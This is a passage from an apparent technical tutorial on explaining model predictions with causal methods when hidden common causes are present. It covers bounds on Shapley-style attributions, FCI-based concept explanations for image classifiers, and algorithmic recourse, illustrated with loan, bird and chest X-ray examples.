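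Solving the polynomial program exactly gives bounds that always contain the true value and are as narrow as possible without further assumptions, but it may take exponentially long. The number of response functions also grows quickly with the number of parents, and a two-valued variable with four two-valued parents has 65,536 of them. Zhang and colleagues approximate the bounds by drawing many models at random, in proportion to how well they fit the records and a prior distribution, and computing the answer in each. When models fit the records equally well, only the prior affects how often each is drawn, so the spread of answers between the bounds depends partly on the prior.

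The same program could bound an attribution directly. A do-Shapley value is a weighted sum of the values $v(T)$, so we can minimise and maximise the sum itself. This can give tighter bounds than bounding each $v(T)$ separately and adding up the worst cases, because the worst cases may come from different causal models.

### Continuous variables

The loan example has only two income levels, which keeps the range of possible values for $p$ fairly narrow. Without further assumptions, the range is 0.5 wide because half the applicants don't have the income we want to impose. If the lender recorded ten equally common income bands, 90% of applicants would be outside any given band, and the range would be 0.9 wide. With exact incomes, almost nobody has the income in question, so the bounds rule out almost nothing. Narrowing them then requires an assumption about how outcomes at different incomes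 are related, such as a limit on how fast savings can change as income rises. If the outcome is continuous and has no maximum, the range has no upper limit even with two income levels, because the average outcome that the other half of applicants would have at the imposed income could be arbitrarily high.

Even without hidden common causes, the bounds on an answer about an individual can be uninformative. In *Partial Counterfactual Identification of Continuous Outcomes with a Curvature Sensitivity Model*, Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) consider a two-valued treatment and a continuous outcome. They ask what outcome to expect for a person under the other treatment, given the outcome that person actually had. They prove that if at least two dimensions of noise affect the outcome, the bounds can cover its entire range, however smooth the equations are.

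We can see why by comparison with the earnings model, which has no hidden common cause. In that model, 80 of every 100 low earners have low savings. If we gave all 100 a high income, 80 would have high savings. At most 20 of those 80 could have had high savings already, so at least 60 of the 80 people with low savings would move to high savings, and the chance for any one of them is between 75% and 100%. We get a range this narrow because the group with low savings is large. If we record savings to the cent, very few people have exactly \$1,234.56. We could assign all of them the highest possible savings under the other income, or the lowest, and the overall distribution would hardly change.

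Melnychuk and colleagues restore informative bounds by assuming more about the equations. The combinations of noise that would produce a given outcome form a curve or surface, and their assumption limits its curvature to at most $\kappa$. Even $\kappa = 0$ generally leaves a range of possible values, which widens as $\kappa$ increases. They trained neural networks to find the bounds, with a penalty for curvature, but they don't know which penalty corresponds to which $\kappa$, and some of the computed ranges were too narrow.

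### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

A maximum curvature is an example of a *sensitivity parameter*, a number that sets how badly a convenient assumption may fail. In a sensitivity analysis, we start with the answer under that assumption and calculate how the answer changes as the parameter grows.

The loan example needs only one parameter. Imagine that everyone has a high income, and let $\delta$ be the gap in high savings between today's high earners and today's low earners. The first group's rate is 0.8, so the second group's is $0.8 - \delta$, and

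$$p = 0.4 + 0.5\,(0.8 - \delta) = 0.8 - 0.5\,\delta.$$

Income's share of A's score is then $0.19 - 0.15\,\delta$ and savings' share is $0.21 + 0.15\,\delta$. Setting $\delta = 0$ gives the shares when there is no hidden cause, and $\delta = 0.3$ gives the earlier figures for family wealth. Income's share exceeds savings' share only if $\delta$ is below about −0.07. For that to happen, today's low earners would have to be at least 7 percentage points more likely than today's high earners to have high savings if both groups had the same income. The lender can't determine from the data whether that's true, but it is much easier to discuss with someone who knows the applicants than whether $p$ exceeds 0.833.

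This parameter does not specify what the hidden cause is. *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders* (2026) contrasts methods that use such a parameter with ones that model the hidden cause explicitly, and cites the economist James Heckman's view that sensitivity analyses will have more influence if they rest on interpretable economic models.

Interpretability matters because somebody has to choose the parameter. *Partial Identification*, a companion to the job-training tutorial, limits the entropy of the hidden cause, which measures how uncertain we remain about that cause after seeing a worker's training and employment. A limit of 0.1 narrows the bounds on the effect from −0.30 and 0.70 to −0.23 and 0.45. The narrower range happens to contain the true effect of 0.27, but the assumption behind it is false, because the simulation's equations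 imply an entropy of about 0.7 bits. Few people could reliably judge by intuition whether a limit of 0.1 is reasonable.

A common remedy is to compare a hypothetical hidden cause with a measured feature. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) estimates the effects of a new software feature from observational data and checks them against an experiment. The estimates matched the experiment for general device performance but not for the outcome that the software was meant to improve, perhaps because of a hidden common cause. The sensitivity analysis calculates how strongly such a cause would have to be related to both the software and the outcome to overturn the estimate. A benchmark feature was more strongly related to both than that, so a hidden cause of similar strength was plausible. However, the benchmark's two relationships were only weakly aligned,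 and a hidden cause with the same weak alignment would produce far less bias. The analysis gave a reason for caution, but without the experiment it couldn't have shown that the estimate was wrong.

### Bounds on feature importance

Nobody seems to have published a method for bounding do-Shapley values directly, although the techniques needed for one have existed for several years. The closest work bounds other quantities.

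*Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2025) bounds how important a feature would be to an ideal predictor that also used the missing features. Its method, UNIVERSE, uses the fact that many different models usually predict a data set about equally well. If we hold the missing features at any fixed value, the ideal predictor becomes a model that uses only the measured features. If each of these models has an error of at most $\epsilon$ on the full data, they all belong to the set of models with error up to $\epsilon$, and the smallest and largest importance in that set give the bounds. A second parameter, $\tau$, widens the bounds to allow for the feature's importance differing between groups with different values of the missing features. The method also adds a margin for sampling error.

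Donnelly and colleagues tested UNIVERSE on four real data sets with artificial labels. They split each one in two, labelled each half using a different small decision tree, and hid which half a record came from. The bounds contained the true importance in more than the intended 80% of trials. But the tests used the correct values of $\epsilon$ and $\tau$, which a real analyst would have to guess.

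Donnelly and colleagues' case study uses credit data from FICO, in which the most powerful predictor of repayment is a risk score that banks often buy from outside agencies. The best decision tree was right 71% of the time, and every near-optimal tree used the score. But if the missing features are important enough that $\epsilon$ could be 0.32, which corresponds to 68% accuracy, the lower bound on the score's importance reaches zero, even with $\tau = 0$. They conclude that other features could easily replace the score. That seems too strong, since a lower bound of zero shows only that the data don't rule this out. The conclusion also concerns prediction, not what causes repayment.

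Other studies start from causal questions:

- *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) bounds the effects of a sensitive attribute, such as gender, along different causal paths, when hidden causes may link the attribute to the outcome and to the variables in between. This is the nearest equivalent to bounding the direct and indirect parts of income's attribution.
- *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals* (2021) bounds scores for how necessary or sufficient a feature was for a decision. The method requires the effects of interventions to be computable from data, so the bounds deal with uncertainty about individuals, not with hidden common causes.
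- *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) bounds how much of the variation in an outcome race, sex and education explain. For people aged 25 to 29, education's share is between 5% and 94%.
- *ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values to divide the confounding in an estimate among the measured variables, but assumes that there are no unmeasured ones.

The bounds on education are so wide partly because the upper bounds aren't as tight as they could be. Even so, they show that a valid range for a feature's importance may be too wide to be of much use.

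### Several answers for the same images

Response types are impractical for images, which have too many possible values to list. Chen, Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *A Causal Bootstrap for Diverse Image Generation under Unobserved Confounding*, instead train several image generators that fit the same data but give different results under interventions. Generators like these could help explain an image classifier by showing what a picture would have looked like if some attribute had been different.

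Each generator assigns images to a limited number of clusters, which represent the hidden cause. Training rewards the generator for reproducing the images and, with a weight $\gamma$, for leaving each image's cluster uncertain. Chen and colleagues raise $\gamma$ step by step and keep the generators that still fit held-out data. They prove that, under certain conditions, a small $\gamma$ changes the predicted effect of an intervention in proportion to $\gamma$, while the loss of fit grows only with $\gamma^2$. Reducing $\gamma$ to a tenth of its value therefore reduces the change in the predicted effect to about a tenth and the loss of fit to about a hundredth.

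Retraining a generator from different random starting points doesn't reveal the range of answers the data allow. When Chen and colleagues retrained an existing method several times, it gave nearly the same answer each time, although the data allowed a wide range. So the earlier warning about proxy models that agree with one another applies in practice.

Two of the experiments have known answers. In one, a hidden variable affects both a handwritten digit and its background colour, and the question is how often the background would be blue if somebody fixed the digit. The other uses photographs of celebrities. The hidden variable is whether the photo is labelled "attractive", and the question is how often people would wear heavy makeup if somebody fixed whether they were young. The last column gives the lowest and highest predictions over four values of $\gamma$.

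| Intervention | True probability | No-assumption bounds | Causal bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit is 0 | 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.82 | 0.49 to 0.72 |
| Digit is 1 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.88 | 0.54 to 0.83 |
| Person is not young | 0.33 | 0.26 to 0.73 | 0.40 to 0.57 |
| Person is young | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.67 | 0.39 to 0.51 |

All the predictions lie within the no-assumption bounds, but in two of the four rows they miss the true probability. Chen and colleagues say that the method guarantees neither full coverage nor sharp bounds. The data therefore allow at least as much disagreement as the spread of predictions shows, and possibly much more. Some generators also fit better than others. For the digits, the typical error in the shares of the four digit and colour combinations ranged from 0.7 to 5 percentage points.

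In a third experiment, on chest X-rays, the hidden causes were the patient's age and the angle of the picture. The generated images resembled unconfounded X-rays more closely than images from two other methods did. The measure of resemblance compares whole collections of images, so it doesn't show whether the medical details were right.

### What an experiment or an instrument would add

The lender needs to learn what savings low earners would have if their income were high. An experiment that randomised savings would add nothing to A's explanation, since the lender can already compute the effect of savings. An experiment that randomised income would give $p$ directly, apart from sampling error.

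An instrument can narrow the bounds on an effect that is not identifiable. In the wage-subsidy lottery, suppose the losers look like the lender's original table, while 70% of the winners have high incomes and 50% have both high incomes and high savings. Applied to each group separately, the no-assumption bounds put $p$ between 0.4 and 0.9 for the losers, as before, and between 0.5 and 0.8 for the winners, since only 30% of them have low incomes. The lottery is random and affects savings only through income, so $p$ must be the same in both groups and therefore lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Savings then come first in A's explanation without any assumption about monotone responses or selection.

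*Instrumental Variables, Selection Models, and Tight Bounds on the Average Treatment Effect* traces bounds of this kind to Manski and compares them with others that need stronger assumptions. The width of Manski's bounds depends on how reliably the instrument, here the lottery, produces high incomes. If 90% of winners had high incomes, the range for $p$ could be at most 0.1 wide, and if all of them did, the lottery would amount to an experiment. The earlier assumption that income affects everyone's savings equally would reduce the range to a single value, 0.65.

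Good instruments are rare. *More on Monotone Instrumental Variables* considers the weaker requirement that average savings at a given income do not fall as the instrument rises. Education might qualify if better-educated applicants would save at least as much as others on the same income.

*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) describes another option, measuring *proxies*, which are variables that carry information about the hidden cause. The lender could ask for the applicant's childhood postcode and whether their parents own a home. Under suitable conditions, two such variables can be enough to correct for family wealth, even though neither measures it directly. The lender would have to argue for those conditions from what it knows about families and money. For example, the parents' owning a home must not help the applicant save in ways unrelated to family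 wealth.

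## Can a prediction be explained when the graph is unknown and relevant features are missing?

Unlike the lender, a hospital that buys a pneumonia classifier may not know what causal graph to draw. It can collect chest X-rays, a radiologist's findings for each one and the classifier's predictions, and it may want to know whether the classifier responds to effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. But the findings may leave out something the classifier uses. Sani and colleagues designed their method for an auditor in this position, who has the model's predictions but no access to its inner workings.

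### Why concepts create hidden common causes

Single pixels make poor explanations because changing one background pixel has no effect on the prediction, even though changing the whole background may alter it completely. Sani and colleagues therefore explain predictions using *concepts*, which are features that people can recognise and perhaps change, such as "effusion" in an X-ray or "curved beak" in a photograph of a bird.

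In this model of how an image comes about, the true label $Y$ (for example, whether the patient has pneumonia) affects the concepts, which may also affect one another. The concepts determine the pixels, which determine the prediction.

A double-headed arrow can reach $\hat{Y}$ if the graph leaves out something the model uses, as the regulator's graph left out income. Nobody can check that a list of concepts is complete. Suppose hospitals X-ray very ill patients lying down, and the classifier uses their posture. Severe illness then affects effusion and also, through posture, the prediction. If the findings include effusion but not posture, latent projection puts a double-headed arrow between effusion and $\hat{Y}$.

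### A Shapley value of zero for a feature that matters

Sani and colleagues give an example of what a missing concept can do to Shapley values. The prediction depends on three concepts, two of which it multiplies together:

$$\hat{Y} = \mu_1 Z_1 + \mu_2 Z_2 + \mu_0 Z_1 Z_3.$$

The true label affects all three concepts, and $Z_2$ and $Z_3$ also affect $Z_1$. Suppose every $\mu$ is 1, each concept averages zero, and the covariance of $Z_1$ and $Z_3$ is 0.6. Consider an image in which $Z_1$ is 0.

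With nothing fixed, the average prediction is $E[Z_1 Z_3] = 0.6$. Fixing $Z_1$ at 0 makes the product zero in every image, so the average falls by 0.6. But if $Z_3$ is already fixed, fixing $Z_1$ changes nothing, because $Z_1$ has mean zero and the average prediction is therefore already zero. $Z_1$ comes before $Z_3$ in half of all orders, so its Shapley value is −0.3. For an image like this one, the general formula is $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_0\,\mathrm{Cov}(Z_1, Z_3)$.

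Now suppose $Z_3$ isn't on the list. The calculation varies only $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, and leaves $Z_3$ at the value $z_3$ that it has in this image. The Shapley value of $Z_1$ becomes

$$(z_1 - E[Z_1])(\mu_0 z_3 + \mu_1),$$

which is zero because $z_1$ equals its average. $Z_1$ disappears from the explanation, even though raising it by one unit would change the prediction by $z_3 + 1$.

The value is exactly zero only for images with an average $Z_1$, and it is wrong for most others. The "correct" value of −0.3 is a marginal Shapley value, so it ignores the effect of $Z_3$ on $Z_1$.

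### What a partial ancestral graph records

If the graph is unknown, we can try to learn it from data. Many graphs imply the same independences, so independence tests can only narrow the choice to a class of graphs. A *partial ancestral graph* shows what these graphs have in common, with a small circle at the end of an edge where they disagree. Since a prediction can't change the contents of the image, every edge between a concept $Z$ and $\hat{Y}$ has an arrowhead at $\hat{Y}$, which leaves four possibilities.

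| Edge | What we can say |
|---|---|
| $Z \to \hat{Y}$ | $Z$ is a cause of the prediction, directly or through other variables |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat{Y}$ | $Z$ is not a cause of the prediction, but they share a hidden cause |
| $Z \circ\!\to \hat{Y}$ | $Z$ may be a cause, may only share a hidden cause with the prediction, or both |
| none | once we know certain other concepts (or none at all), $Z$ tells us nothing more about the prediction |

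Two variables joined by an ordinary arrow may also share a hidden common cause. $Z$ may have an influence even when an edge is missing, because it may act entirely through other concepts on the list.

The standard way to learn such a graph is the *Fast Causal Inference* (FCI) algorithm of Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. In outline, it works like this:

1. Link every pair of variables.
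2. For each pair, test whether the two are independent given some set of other variables. If they are, remove the edge and remember the set.
3. Find variables $A$, $B$ and $C$ where $B$ is linked to both of the others but $A$ and $C$ are not linked. If $B$ was not in the set that made $A$ and $C$ independent, draw arrowheads at $B$ on both edges. If $B$ had caused either of them, $A$ and $C$ would have been dependent until we held $B$ fixed.
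4. Work out which other arrowheads and tails follow from these and from any background knowledge.

### Shapes

Sani and colleagues first tried this on artificial images whose causal structure they knew. Each image contains some combination of horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. The true label makes both kinds of bar more likely, and vertical bars make horizontal ones more likely. Horizontal bars and circles each make triangles more likely.

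The classifier consists of a neural network that detects the four shapes and a logistic regression that predicts the label from them. It labeled 77.89% of 20,000 images correctly. The regression's coefficients are large for the two bars and close to zero for the other shapes, so in effect it predicts a label of 1 when both bars are present. Triangles make no difference to the prediction, but by the simulation's equations they appear in about 62% of the images that the classifier labels 1 and only 21% of the rest, so they would count as important under a measure of association.

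To imitate an incomplete list of concepts, Sani and colleagues left out the horizontal bar and ran FCI on the other three shapes and the prediction. We can follow its reasoning:

- Circles are independent of the prediction, so FCI removes that edge.
- Triangles are linked to both circles and the prediction, and circles and the prediction are independent without holding triangles fixed. The arrowheads therefore meet at triangles, which means that triangles don't cause the prediction.
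- The prediction doesn't cause triangles either, so the edge is double-headed.
- Nothing shows whether vertical bars cause the prediction or only share a hidden cause with it, so FCI marks them as a possible cause.

The conclusion about triangles depends on having circles on the list. Circles make triangles more common, so if triangles affected the prediction, circles would too. Without circles, FCI would have marked triangles as a possible cause, as it did vertical bars.

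The double-headed arrow also shows that the list is missing a cause of the prediction, but it doesn't show that this cause is the horizontal bar. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) makes the general point that a method can detect confounding without identifying the confounder.

### Birds and X-rays

The first experiment on real data used photographs of birds that people had annotated with 312 attributes. Sani and colleagues merged these attributes into 26 concepts and grouped the species into nine classes, such as gulls and sparrows. The second experiment used chest X-rays, half from patients with pneumonia and half with "no findings" in the radiologist's report. In both experiments, they trained a neural network on the pixels, ran FCI on many random resamples of the data (bootstrap samples), and counted how often FCI identified each concept as a cause or possible cause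 of the prediction.

| | Birds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 3,538 | 240 |
| Accuracy on test images | 86.57% | 74.55% |
| Concepts | 26 | 7 |
| Bootstrap samples | 50 | 100 |
| Most stable causes or possible causes | wing shape, wing pattern, tail shape | atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), infiltration, effusion |

Wing colour and tail pattern did not seem to matter for the bird predictions, nor did masses and nodules for the pneumonia predictions. Sani and colleagues consider the X-ray results reassuring because the three stable findings are clinically relevant to pneumonia.

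They also applied SHAP and *LIME*, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one image and highlights the regions that count for or against the prediction. Both methods highlighted much of the bird or the lung. Neither could distinguish wing shape from wing pattern, because shape and pattern are in the same place in the picture.

This is a limitation of pixel-level explanations, but we learn little about causal discovery from the comparison. The names "wing shape" and "wing pattern" come from the annotations, so Shapley values computed for the same 26 concepts would have had the same names. LIME and SHAP also explain one image at a time, whereas FCI describes the classifier's behaviour over a population of images.

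### How far can we trust the learned graph?

FCI relies on *faithfulness*, the assumption that every independence in the data reflects the structure of the graph rather than a coincidence. This can fail if two effects of a variable cancel out. It can also fail when one variable is an exact function of others, as in the loan example. The four kinds of applicant have four different scores, so the score determines both income and savings. Once we hold the score fixed, neither can vary, and a test finds no dependence between them. FCI would then delete the edge between income and savings, and its output would imply that the score causes at least one of them. Sani and colleagues assume that no concept is an exact function of others, and their classifiers' predictions depend on details of the pixels that the concepts don't capture.

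Small samples are a more common problem. FCI removes an edge when a test fails to find dependence, but the test may fail because there are too few images. The bird experiment allowed tests that held up to four concepts fixed. Four concepts with five values each have 625 combinations, so the 3,538 images average fewer than six per combination. Resampling shows how much the results vary by chance, but it doesn't correct an error that recurs in most of the samples. *FoundCause* (2026) instead uses a pretrained model to predict the links, their directions and the hidden common causes from the data.

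The way Sani and colleagues prepared the data also affects what their analysis can show. They put blue, yellow and red into one category, so the analysis could not have detected whether the classifier distinguished red wings from blue ones. In the X-ray data, every image without pneumonia has a value of zero for all seven findings. If the network distinguished the two groups by something else, such as posture, its predictions would still be correlated with any finding that is common among the pneumonia patients.

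FCI allows for hidden causes like this by marking a finding as only a possible cause. But the stability scores combine possible causes with definite ones. Any concept that FCI can't separate from the prediction is a possible cause unless something rules it out. So a high score may mean only that the concept has a stable association with the prediction, one the other listed concepts don't explain. In the X-ray experiment, the arrows from the three stable findings were definite in some samples and uncertain in others.

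Nobody knows which concepts the two image classifiers use, so we can't check the results. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that if the data can't rule out hidden causes, an analysis may support only negative conclusions. They also recommend that experts help choose the concepts. They looked for an existing method to extract suitable concepts automatically but found none that worked.

*A Causal Argumentation Method for Explainability of Machine Learning Models* (Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio, 2026) uses FCI to build arguments for and against an outcome, such as a passenger's survival on the Titanic. Its graph includes the real outcome rather than a model's prediction, so it explains who survived, not how a classifier works. Agreement with SHAP and a decision tree, which the paper counts as validation, is weak evidence that the links are causal, because both methods measure association.

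### Learning a graph without hidden causes

A simpler option is to assume no hidden common causes. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns a graph using the *PC algorithm*, a relative of FCI that makes this assumption and whose graphs have no double-headed arrows. It estimates the strength of each arrow by regression and computes Shapley values from interventions on the learned graph. It then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by that feature's share of the total causal strength and rescales the results to add up to the right total.

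In one simulation used to test Causal SHAP, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, which has no effect on the risk. A standard version of SHAP gives coffee an attribution of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gives it zero. Zero is correct as a claim about what causes lung cancer, but it could be wrong as an explanation of the model, which had coffee as an input and may well have used it. The test's reference values came from ordinary SHAP values computed without coffee, which favours methods that give coffee no credit.

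Deleting smoking from the simulated data shows what happens when the assumption fails. Coffee and cancer risk remain correlated after we adjust for stress, and PC can only represent this as one of them causing the other. If the arrow points from coffee to risk, regression gives coffee an effect of about 0.9 per unit, although its real effect is zero. FCI would mark coffee as a possible cause, which is less informative but true. In the shapes example, PC's rules alone would draw an arrow from the prediction to triangles, which would mean that the classifier's output causes triangles to appear in the image.

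Ng and colleagues also tested Causal SHAP on two medical data sets. They added features to a model from most to least important and measured how well it predicted. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the next best method scored 0.8589. The scores varied by about 0.02 between runs, so this difference means little. A method can also score well on this test by ranking useful predictors highly, whether or not they are causes. Ng and colleagues plan to use FCI to allow for hidden variables.

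### From a partial ancestral graph to the size of an effect

FCI's output doesn't include the sizes of effects. In the shapes simulation, the classifier predicts 1 for 80% of images with a vertical bar and for none of the images without one. The simulation's equations imply that the difference between these rates would be 72 percentage points if somebody set whether each image had a vertical bar. An auditor who knew only that vertical bars are a possible cause could not calculate this number from the data. The no-assumption bounds on the effect are −9 and 91 percentage points.

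Other partial ancestral graphs do determine the size of an effect. An effect is identifiable from such a graph if we can compute it from the observed distribution and get the same answer for every causal graph in the class it represents. *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2019) addressed the problem of identifying effects from such a class. Jaber, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Causal Identification under Markov equivalence*, later extended the solution to effects within subgroups and proved their algorithm complete, meaning that if it fails, the effect is not identifiable in at least one graph in the class.

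Much depends on which arrows are *visible*, meaning that no graph in the class has a hidden common cause of the two variables they connect. Data can establish this, as in the wage-subsidy example. Suppose the lottery is random, and that among people with the same income, winners and losers are equally likely to have high savings. FCI would then draw arrows from the lottery to income and from income to savings. The second arrow would be visible, because a hidden common cause of income and savings would make savings depend on the lottery among people with the same income. The effect of income on savings would be $P(s \mid i)$.

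In the earlier lottery figures, 80% of high-income losers have high savings, but only 71% of high-income winners do. Some of the winners have high incomes only because they won, so a smaller share of them come from wealthy families. Because of this difference in savings, FCI keeps all three variables linked, and the effect isn't identifiable from the learned graph. If the lottery affects savings only through income, the difference is evidence of a hidden common cause, but FCI isn't given that information.

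*Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias* (Chen and Mooij, 2026) extends these results to data from a selected population. The X-ray experiment used such data, because the choice of images depended on the diagnosis and the findings. The paper's algorithm is also complete, but it computes effects for the selected population, which here would be an artificial mixture of pneumonia patients and people with no findings. When an effect isn't identifiable, an algorithm in *Root Cause Analysis with Latent Confounders using Partial Ancestral Graphs* (2026) can compute bounds on it from the partial ancestral graph and the data.

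### Removing the confounding instead

In *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, Bahadori and Heckerman (2020) try to remove the influence of hidden causes from the concepts used to explain a prediction. They work with *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict concepts from an image and then predict the label from those concepts. Hidden features of a photograph, such as its lighting, can affect both the pixels and the annotator's judgement of the concepts. For example, one annotator was certain that a pelagic cormorant had a green back, apparently because of the colour of the scene and its reflections.

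Their solution uses the bird's species as an instrument:

1. Replace each concept's score with its average for the species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Train a second network to predict the species from the predicted concepts.

If the hidden cause is independent of species, it shifts every species' average by the same amount, so it can't create differences between them. For the cormorant, the annotator's score for a green back was 1, the species average was 0.12, and the corrected model predicted 0.11. The correct species was among the model's top five guesses for 49.3% of test images, up from 39.5%.

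The independence assumption is doubtful for many photographs. People usually photograph gulls near water, so if blue light from the sea affects the annotations, it also affects the gulls' average. Averaging also discards real differences within a species, such as those between males and females. *MCCE* (2024) addresses the related problem of estimating the effects of recorded concepts on a black-box model's output when other relevant concepts are unobserved.

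We can also build a model in which the concepts and the output have no hidden common cause. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) adds layers to an existing network so that the input can affect the output only through a list of concepts. Each concept is a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present. The paper tests each concept's effect by setting its vector to zero and measuring how much the output changes. On the bird photographs, concepts labelled as present accounted for 91.3% of the effect on predictions, compared with 41.6% in an ordinary concept bottleneck model. This test favours the new design, which already keeps the vectors of absent concepts close to zero, so setting them to zero changes little.

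The explanation also applies to the new layers, not the original classifier, so it wouldn't help a hospital audit a system it has already bought. The vector for "red breast" might still respond to something else in the image, such as a forest background. De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, go further and arrange the concepts inside the model according to a causal graph of the real world, which again raises the question of where the graph comes from.

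If the auditor can run the classifier on new images, the most direct test is to edit the images. Sani and colleagues cite a study in which researchers compared a commercial skin-cancer classifier's diagnoses of the same pictures with and without violet highlighting, and found that the highlighting significantly affected the diagnosis. *OCCAM* (2026) automates this kind of test by removing one concept at a time from an image and measuring how much the prediction changes. It doesn't need a fixed list of concepts or assume faithfulness.

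Editing a concept out of an image leaves a gap that something has to fill, and the classifier may respond to the filling. Erasing fluid from an X-ray also leaves the rest of the image as it was, like editing only the income field on a loan form, whereas draining the fluid from the patient might change other parts of the X-ray too, because fluid around a lung can make part of the lung collapse.

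## Do hidden common causes undermine advice on how to change a decision?

Applicant B, who has low income and low savings, scored 0.1 and didn't get a loan. B probably cares less about which feature caused the low score than about what to do before applying again. Researchers call advice on this *recourse*.

### Editing the form is not the same as changing the facts

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the inputs closest to the applicant's own that would have led to a different decision. Changing only B's savings entry to high raises the score to 0.7, just enough for the loan, while changing only the income entry raises it to 0.3. The explanation is therefore that B would have got the loan with high savings.

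That is true of the model, but it can mislead someone who wants advice, because changing one thing in a person's life may change others. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that approves people whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. An applicant who earns 1 and spends 0.5 would qualify with another 0.5 of income if their spending stayed the same. But if people spend $\alpha$ of every extra unit they earn, a raise of $\delta$ widens the gap by only $(1-\alpha)\delta$, so the applicant needs a raise of $0.5/(1-\alpha)$. If people spend half of any raise, the applicant needs a raise of 1, and if they spend all of it, no raise is enough.

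For B, the mistake could go the other way. Raising only the income on the form appears useless, but actually earning more might help B save, and with both features high the score would be 0.9.

Causal recourse therefore treats an action as an intervention on the real-world features and looks for the cheapest one that works:

$$\min_a \ \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad E\bigl[f(X_{do(a)}) \mid X = x\bigr] \ge 0.7.$$

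Here $x$ stands for the person's present features and $X_{do(a)}$ for the features the same person would have after the action. The lender sets the threshold.

### Why an average effect is not enough

Conditioning on $X = x$ makes this a counterfactual question about what a raise would do for people who now have B's record, not for applicants in general. To answer it from a known causal model, we first use the record to infer what we can about B's background variables. We then change the equation for income and run the other equations with those background variables.

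The first step can matter a lot. With the earlier figures for family wealth, the average score would be 0.69 if everyone had a high income. That average covers all applicants, half of whom come from wealthy families. Only 10% of applicants who, like B, have low income and low savings come from such families, so a raise would help B less than the average suggests.

Even a perfect experiment may not show how a change would affect one person. In another example from Plečko and colleagues, $X$ is a fair coin, $U$ is noise with a bell-curve distribution centred on zero, and the lender approves anyone with $W \ge 1$. In the first model, $W = X + U$. In the second, $W = X + U$ when $X = 0$ and $W = X - U$ when $X = 1$. Since $U$ and $-U$ have the same distribution, the two models give the same observational data and the same experimental results. Suppose an applicant has $X = 0$ and $W = 0.5$, so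 $U = 0.5$ in both models. Setting $X$ to 1 would raise $W$ to 1.5 in the first model but leave it at 0.5 in the second, so advising the applicant to change $X$ would lead to approval only in the first.

This example has no hidden common causes, so they add to a problem that recourse already has. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, data alone can't in general guarantee that it will work, and we also need to know the true equations.

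### Uncertain equations without hidden causes

Karimi and colleagues offer two ways to give advice that will probably work. Both assume a known graph without hidden common causes.

The first method assumes that each feature is a function of its causes plus bell-curve noise. It uses a *Gaussian process* to average over many functions that fit the data instead of choosing one, which gives a probability distribution over what would happen to this particular person. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average result of an action among people who match this person on the features that the action doesn't affect. If B raises income, the loan example has no such features left, so this method would use the average for all applicants.

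Both methods can also include a safety margin, so that the expected score must exceed the threshold by some multiple of the score's standard deviation. Karimi and colleagues tested them on simulated loan applicants with seven features, including income, education and savings. The next table gives the results for logistic regression, one of three prediction models. Cost is the size of the recommended change as a percentage of the features' ranges.

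| How the method treats the equations | Advice that worked | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| knows the true equations | 100% | 15.8 |
| fits one linear model | 19% | 15.4 |
| fits one flexible model | 41% | 15.6 |
| averages over many functions | 100% | 18.0 |
| averages over similar people (neural network) | 94% | 23.7 |

The single-model methods look for the smallest change that moves the applicant past the decision threshold, so a small error in the fitted equations can leave the applicant below it. The safety margin prevents most of these failures but requires a modestly larger change. The differences were smaller for the other two prediction models, where advice from the linear fit worked 80% and 94% of the time.

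A safety margin of this kind, like double robustness, doesn't protect against a hidden common cause that the graph leaves out. Karimi and colleagues suggest that when some relations are confounded, advisers should either recommend only actions whose effects are still identifiable or use bounds on the effects.

### Bounds on the result of an action

Von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, worked out the second suggestion. Their method requires features with finitely many values, the observed distribution, and a causal graph that shows which features may share hidden causes. It makes no assumption about the form of the equations:

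1. Replace the hidden causes with response types, as in the earlier bounds on income's effect. A person's types determine all their features, both now and after any action.
2. Give each combination of types $r$ an unknown share $q_r$ of the population. The shares must add up to 1 and reproduce the observed distribution.
3. For a person with features $x$ and an action $a$, keep only the combinations that would have produced $x$. Write $R(x)$ for these combinations and $f_a(r)$ for the prediction that $r$ would lead to after the action. The expected prediction is then

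$$E\bigl[f(X_{do(a)}) \mid X = x\bigr] = \frac{1}{P(x)} \sum_{r \in R(x)} q_r\, f_a(r).$$

4. Find the smallest and largest values of this expression over all the shares allowed in step 2.
5. Recommend the cheapest action whose lower bound clears the decision threshold. Recourse is then *guaranteed in expectation*.

If any feature may share hidden causes with any other, the problem in step 4 is a linear program. Features that the action doesn't affect keep their present values. If the action affects no other features, the lender doesn't need bounds and can run the model on the new inputs.

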